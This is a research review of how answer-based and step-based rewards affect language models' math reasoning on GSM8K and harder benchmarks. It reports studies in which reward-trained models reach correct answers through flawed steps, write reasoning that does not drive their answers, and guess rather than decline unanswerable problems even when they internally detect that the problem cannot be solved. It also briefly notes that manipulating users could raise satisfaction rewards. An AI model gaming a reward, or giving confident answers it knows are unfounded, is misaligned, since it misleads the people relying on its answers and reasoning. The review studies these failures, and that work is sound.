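Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind and had people mark its reasoning. They reported answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong final number, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

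Raters saw the problem, GSM8K's solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The trace error for each trained model is based on 200 problems it answered correctly, and more than one rater checked each solution.

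The researchers started from two versions of the model, one given only five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) and the other trained to imitate GSM8K's written solutions. They then applied expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning similar to STaR. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned to imitate ones that ended in the right number.

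Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to score solutions step by step. The outcome-trained model learned from the answer key, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did, with every step in a solution labelled "correct" if the final answer was right. The step-trained model learned from 9,856 human labels on the steps of 1,560 solutions. They used these models to pick one of 96 solutions at test time and, in some runs, to select the solutions for expert iteration. Without a reward model, they took a majority vote. The table gives error rates in per cent.

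| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt only | majority | 41.5 | not measured |
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | majority | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | majority | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | majority | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | outcome-trained | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
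| Imitation | outcome-trained | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | step-trained | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot, then RL with outcome-trained model | outcome-trained | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then RL with outcome-trained model | outcome-trained | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then RL with step-trained model | step-trained | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Rewarding final answers cut the few-shot model's answer error from 41.5% to 23.5%, nearly as low as training it to imitate full written solutions. But about a fifth of the rewarded model's correct answers came with faulty reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but explained the second step by writing "there are 2 days in a day".

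The raters often disagreed. The lower end of each range counts only errors that both found, and the upper end counts errors that either found. For the model with 19.8% trace error, they disagreed on nearly a quarter of the solutions. Imitation had lower error rates at both ends of the range, but with 200 solutions per model, the average difference of 8.4 points is only a little over two standard errors.

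The experiment also can't show that the reward made the few-shot model's reasoning worse, because nobody measured that model's trace error before the training. The imitation-trained model's trace error rose from 11.4% before the training to 12.1% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How an answer key produced a step-checker

The outcome-trained reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise correct steps because this is easier than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics. A wrong step in arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong, whereas manipulating a user, for example, may raise the user's reported satisfaction.

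Most of the improvement in reasoning came from selecting solutions at test time. When the outcome-trained reward model chose among the imitation-trained model's 96 solutions, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4% without reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning brought it to 3.4%, a difference well within the noise. The source of the reward seemed to matter more for the few-shot model. With the same kind of test-time selection, its trace error was 12.4% when reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and 5.5% when it used the reward model's scores.

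### Sound steps after GRPO

Two later studies trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on GSM8K and examined its reasoning. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check the model's solutions for errors before and after training. Among problems that both versions solved, up to 96% of the trained model's solutions had no detected error, a higher share than the starting model's.

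The judge was unreliable, however. It correctly classified only 57.8% of a set of human-marked solutions. Half of that set had no errors, so always answering "no error" would have scored 50%. The largest reported gain, from 0% to about 85%, is on problems that only the trained model solved. The study doesn't count a solution with a wrong answer as coherent, so the starting model had to score zero on these problems.

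Palandye, Glick and Kaul (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, 2026) compared rewarding the answer with rewarding the steps. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in GSM8K's written solution. They checked whether the reasoning was valid on 45 test problems.

| Reward | GSM8K accuracy, % | Valid reasoning, % of 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1 | 56 |
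| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |

On these figures, rewarding only the answer made the reasoning less sound, but the fall from 56% to 40% is seven problems out of 45 in a single run and could be chance. According to the abstract, the steps-only reward led to more valid steps, but in the table its reasoning is the least valid of all. The solutions it produced were long and sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. The steps-only reward comes from a program that matches numbers without checking whether the sentences around them make sense, so it is a poor substitute for the human marking in Uesato and colleagues' study.

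In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) also trained on GSM8K and report better reasoning from GRPO than from DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected solutions. A judge model gave the GRPO version of their 14-billion-parameter model 0.75 out of 1 and the DPO version 0.58. They did not score the model before this training, so the result doesn't show whether GRPO improved the reasoning or harmed it less than DPO did.

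### Flawed solutions that persist

Results from harder mathematics also conflict. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to judge correct solutions to competition-level problems from the DAPO-Math collection. In three models, 20% to 40% of the correct solutions contained flawed reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The reweighting formula predicts a constant share, but Wen and colleagues, using a different judge, found that the share of sound solutions rose.

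As a remedy, Ding and colleagues give a solution +1 if its answer is correct and its reasoning is sound, 0 if its answer is correct but its reasoning is flawed, and −1 if its answer is wrong. They identify flawed reasoning with a smaller model trained to find the first error in a solution. The effect on flawed solutions changes as the model improves. If a group of eight has one flawed solution and seven wrong ones, the mean reward is −0.875, so the flawed solution's 0 is above average and it becomes more likely. If the group has six sound solutions, one flawed and one wrong, the mean is 0.625 and the flawed solution becomes less likely. In their runs, this reward reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

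All these studies rely on a person or a model to judge reasoning written in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, instead used iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school problems in which a program can check every step. They trained a 124-million-parameter model to imitate only valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, almost every correct answer had valid reasoning, but on the hardest problems they tested, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid reasoning.

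More than half of those invalid solutions contained no arithmetic or formal error and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one example, two quantities equal 21, so using one in place of the other doesn't change the result. Such coincidences are more common in iGSM than in GSM8K, because iGSM calculates with only the numbers 0 to 22.

The model was never trained with a reward, so rewarding answers can't have caused these errors. They appeared when the problems became longer than those in training. A check on a model's reasoning that works well on familiar problems may therefore be less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

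Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions with 10% of the tokens shuffled in each sentence before the answer. None of its written solutions passed the checks, but its accuracy on problems with 23 operations was 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean solutions. Written steps can evidently help a model find an answer even when they don't validly derive it.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

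Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested one part of this. They cut a solution off after each token, made the model answer at once, and measured the probability of the answer it had given after its full reasoning. Their score is

(1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

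where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the answer's probability after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probabilities.

If a model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.9 before it reasons about the cookies, and the probability stays there throughout, the score is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, the score is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms).

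A second score measures whether the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if both attempts gave the same answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by reward on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. The first score fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17, so the training had no consistent effect. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, which suggests those tasks didn't require written steps.

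GSM8K was not among the tasks. Written steps clearly helped OpenAI's six-billion-parameter model in 2021. But Palandye and colleagues' untrained half-billion-parameter model solved 33.1% of the problems when it answered directly, so current models may not need written steps for many of the easier problems.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested already trained models on GSM8K and found that 91% to 93% of DeepSeek-R1's steps were necessary for its answers, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper attributes the difference to R1's reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in many other ways. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of the written reasoning generally declined during reward training in models that process both images and text.

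Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both scores. One was to train the model to imitate a small number of good solutions before the reward training, and the other was to add the scores to the reward. The second method matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training.

### Problems that have no answer

Every GSM8K problem is meant to have an answer, and the usual reward is zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong number. A guess that is right 5% of the time gets an average reward of 0.05, so guessing is always rewarded at least as well as declining. In any group with a correct solution, GRPO makes declining less likely. If a model never declines during training, GRPO doesn't directly discourage declining, so any change in how the model handles unanswerable questions is a side effect.

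Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four models they trained with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems from DeepScaleR, not on GSM8K. They tested the models on unanswerable word problems from UMWP. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of them before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. Only a boxed "I don't know" counted as declining, so a model that pointed out the missing information without writing this got no credit.

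In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must use the average of the remaining numbers to find the erased one. Song and colleagues removed the information that the numbers start at 1. The reward-trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To restore the model's ability to decline, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the model for declining them. In a manual check, about 87% of o3-mini's changes were correct. The table shows percentages after ordinary training and after training with the replacements. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions.

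| Model | UMWP declined | SelfAware declined | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would score 100%.

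The reward also gives models a reason to decline hard problems that do have an answer. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and would solve it with probability p otherwise. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average and declining earns u, so declining pays better when

u > p / (1 + p)

The model should decline a problem it would solve 90% of the time only if u is above 47%. For a problem it would solve 10% of the time, it should decline if u is above 9%. This may partly explain why accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on AMC23, a harder test, though it has only 40 problems.

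### Doubts that don't reach the answer

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made GSM8K problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The cookie problem, for example, would no longer mention the batches that Beth baked. The benchmark has 20 datasets in total, and a judge model with 88% accuracy checks whether each response declines to give a definite answer.

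Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they started from. Both learned by imitating long solutions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a reward. The Tülu 3 models are more direct evidence because Lambert and colleagues released versions from before and after reward training, which used GSM8K, MATH and instruction-following prompts. The models declined less often after reward training, but on questions with missing information the sharp drop came earlier, when they learned by imitation.

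The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't report it. Allowing s1.1 to reason at greater length improved its accuracy but did not make it decline more of the unanswerable GSM8K problems. An instruction describing when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models decline unanswerable questions, without making them decline many more answerable ones.

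### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

The direct alternative is to penalise wrong answers more than declining. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did this with GRPO on GSM8K, starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost λ. A model that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, so answering pays when

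λ < p / (1 − p)

The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at about 2.34.

With λ at 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering. At that penalty, answering breaks even at an accuracy of about 75%, which the model could plausibly reach during training. With λ at four times the threshold, it ended up declining at least 97% of the test problems in both runs, when ideally it would have kept answering those it solved more than about 90% of the time. On a logic task in the same study, an update that changed the model's verdict on one problem changed it almost equally on others, which may be why the model learned to decline in general. The experiment included no unanswerable problems, so it doesn't show whether the model could recognise them.

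*Abstain-R1* (2026) discourages blanket declining by subtracting a point when the model declines a solvable problem. Declining an unanswerable problem earns 0.3 points, or a full point if the model also identifies what is missing. With these rewards, a model that would solve a problem 10% of the time should decline only if the problem is at least 52% likely to be unanswerable, even if the model is certain to identify what is missing. Under Song and colleagues' reward, the threshold was 9%.

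Uesato and colleagues also used their step-trained reward model to withhold the lowest-scoring 30% of answers, which cut the error rate from 14.1% for all answers to 2.7% for the rest. With an outcome-trained reward model, the same procedure reduced errors about fivefold for the imitation-trained model but only threefold for the few-shot model trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model can judge an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it are sound.
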